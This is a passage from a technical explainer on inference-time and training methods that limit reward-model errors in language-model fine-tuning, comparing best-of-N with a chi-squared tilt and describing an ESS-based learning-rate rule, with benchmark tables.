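The first term falls as N grows, because the group becomes more likely to include a good answer. The second rises, because it also becomes more likely to include an overrated one. Even with the best N, the regret shrinks only like ε^(2/3), and a matching lower bound shows that this is a real limit of the method. The chi-squared method has a regret of at most about

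ε√C + βC + ε²/β

for any sufficiently large N. With β = ε/√C, this is of order ε√C and matches the worst-case limit up to a constant. For R = 1, C = 16 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.19 for best-of-N and 0.04 for the chi-squared method.

The second bound doesn't contain N, so once there are enough completions to approximate the target, drawing more doesn't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee still depends on the strength of the tilt, through the term ε²/β. In the example with one bad completion in a thousand, lowering β to 0.001 would put all the probability on the bad completions. Exponential weights put nearly all of it there at a much higher temperature.

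Huang and colleagues also note that the exponential tilt can fail to reach the ε√C guarantee whatever the temperature. It can also be slow to sample from. If rewards lie between 0 and R, drawing an exact sample by rejection sampling can take about exp(R/β) attempts, compared with about R/β for the chi-squared target. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 attempts compared with 10, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

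The experiments support the theory best when the reward model is weak. Huang and colleagues tested four reward models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general test (MMLU). Phi-3-Mini generated the answers. The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini for the smallest and largest reward models, with groups of 8,192.

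| Test | Reward model | Chi-squared method | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
| GSM8K | ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 ± 0.9 | +13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU | OASST | −0.7 ± 4.8 | −5.6 ± 5.5 |
| MMLU | ARMO-RM | +21.1 ± 5.6 | +16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH | OASST | +3.4 ± 3.8 | +3.3 ± 4.0 |
| MATH | ARMO-RM | +26.7 ± 4.0 | +21.7 ± 4.2 |

The chi-squared method scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons across all four reward models, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because the paper used the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, which often does better with a smaller N. The paper suggests that the differences were small because each answer was simply right or wrong. The ideal distribution then raises the probability of every correct answer by the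 same factor, and another theorem in the paper shows that best-of-N is close to optimal in this case.

Training on the linear weights should give fine-tuning the same benefit, because the weighted completions approximate the same target. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier training method, χPO, that has the same guarantee. Their experiments sampled from a fixed model, so they don't show how a network would generalise from the weighted completions or what would happen over repeated rounds.

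### Smaller steps when the effective sample size is low

A trainer can also leave the weights unchanged and take smaller steps on batches where they are concentrated. *Stable Asynchrony* multiplies the learning rate by √(ESS fraction / reference fraction), with fresh data as the reference. The squared learning rate is then proportional to the ESS and cancels the 1/ESS in the gradient's variance, so steps are about equally noisy however concentrated the weights are. The square root comes from a common rule of thumb for the AdamW optimiser, which is to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

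The full method combines this rule with a cap of 8 on the policy ratio and a baseline that gives more influence to completions with large ratios and large gradients. It computes the ESS before capping the ratios, because capping would hide the problem. The next table compares the method with synchronous training, which waits for fresh completions before each update. All three tests used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

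| Test | Age of completions (updates) | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, full method | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles | up to 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | up to 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | up to 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The method stayed stable with completions up to 128 updates old. On MATH-500, adding only the learning-rate rule to the cap improved stability and accuracy, and adding the baseline as well worked best. Using a tenfold lower learning rate for every step also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. The benefit therefore seems to come from shrinking the unreliable steps specifically.

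A trainer could apply the same rule to reward weights. The typical ESS fraction at the chosen temperature is a better reference than 1, because a reference of 1 would only lower the learning rate throughout training.

This rule reduces variance but does almost nothing about reward errors. In the batch of eight at β = 1, a reference of 1 would shrink the step to 57 per cent of its usual length, but the top completion would still supply 60 per cent of the weight. If the reward model overrates the same kind of answer in every batch, training still moves in the wrong direction, only more slowly.

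The rule can also slow the learning of rare good answers. In the earlier example, where an excellent answer appears once in a thousand attempts, batches of 64 without that answer get a full step of plain imitation. A batch that contains it has an ESS of 1.01, so with a reference of 1 the rule cuts the step to about an eighth.
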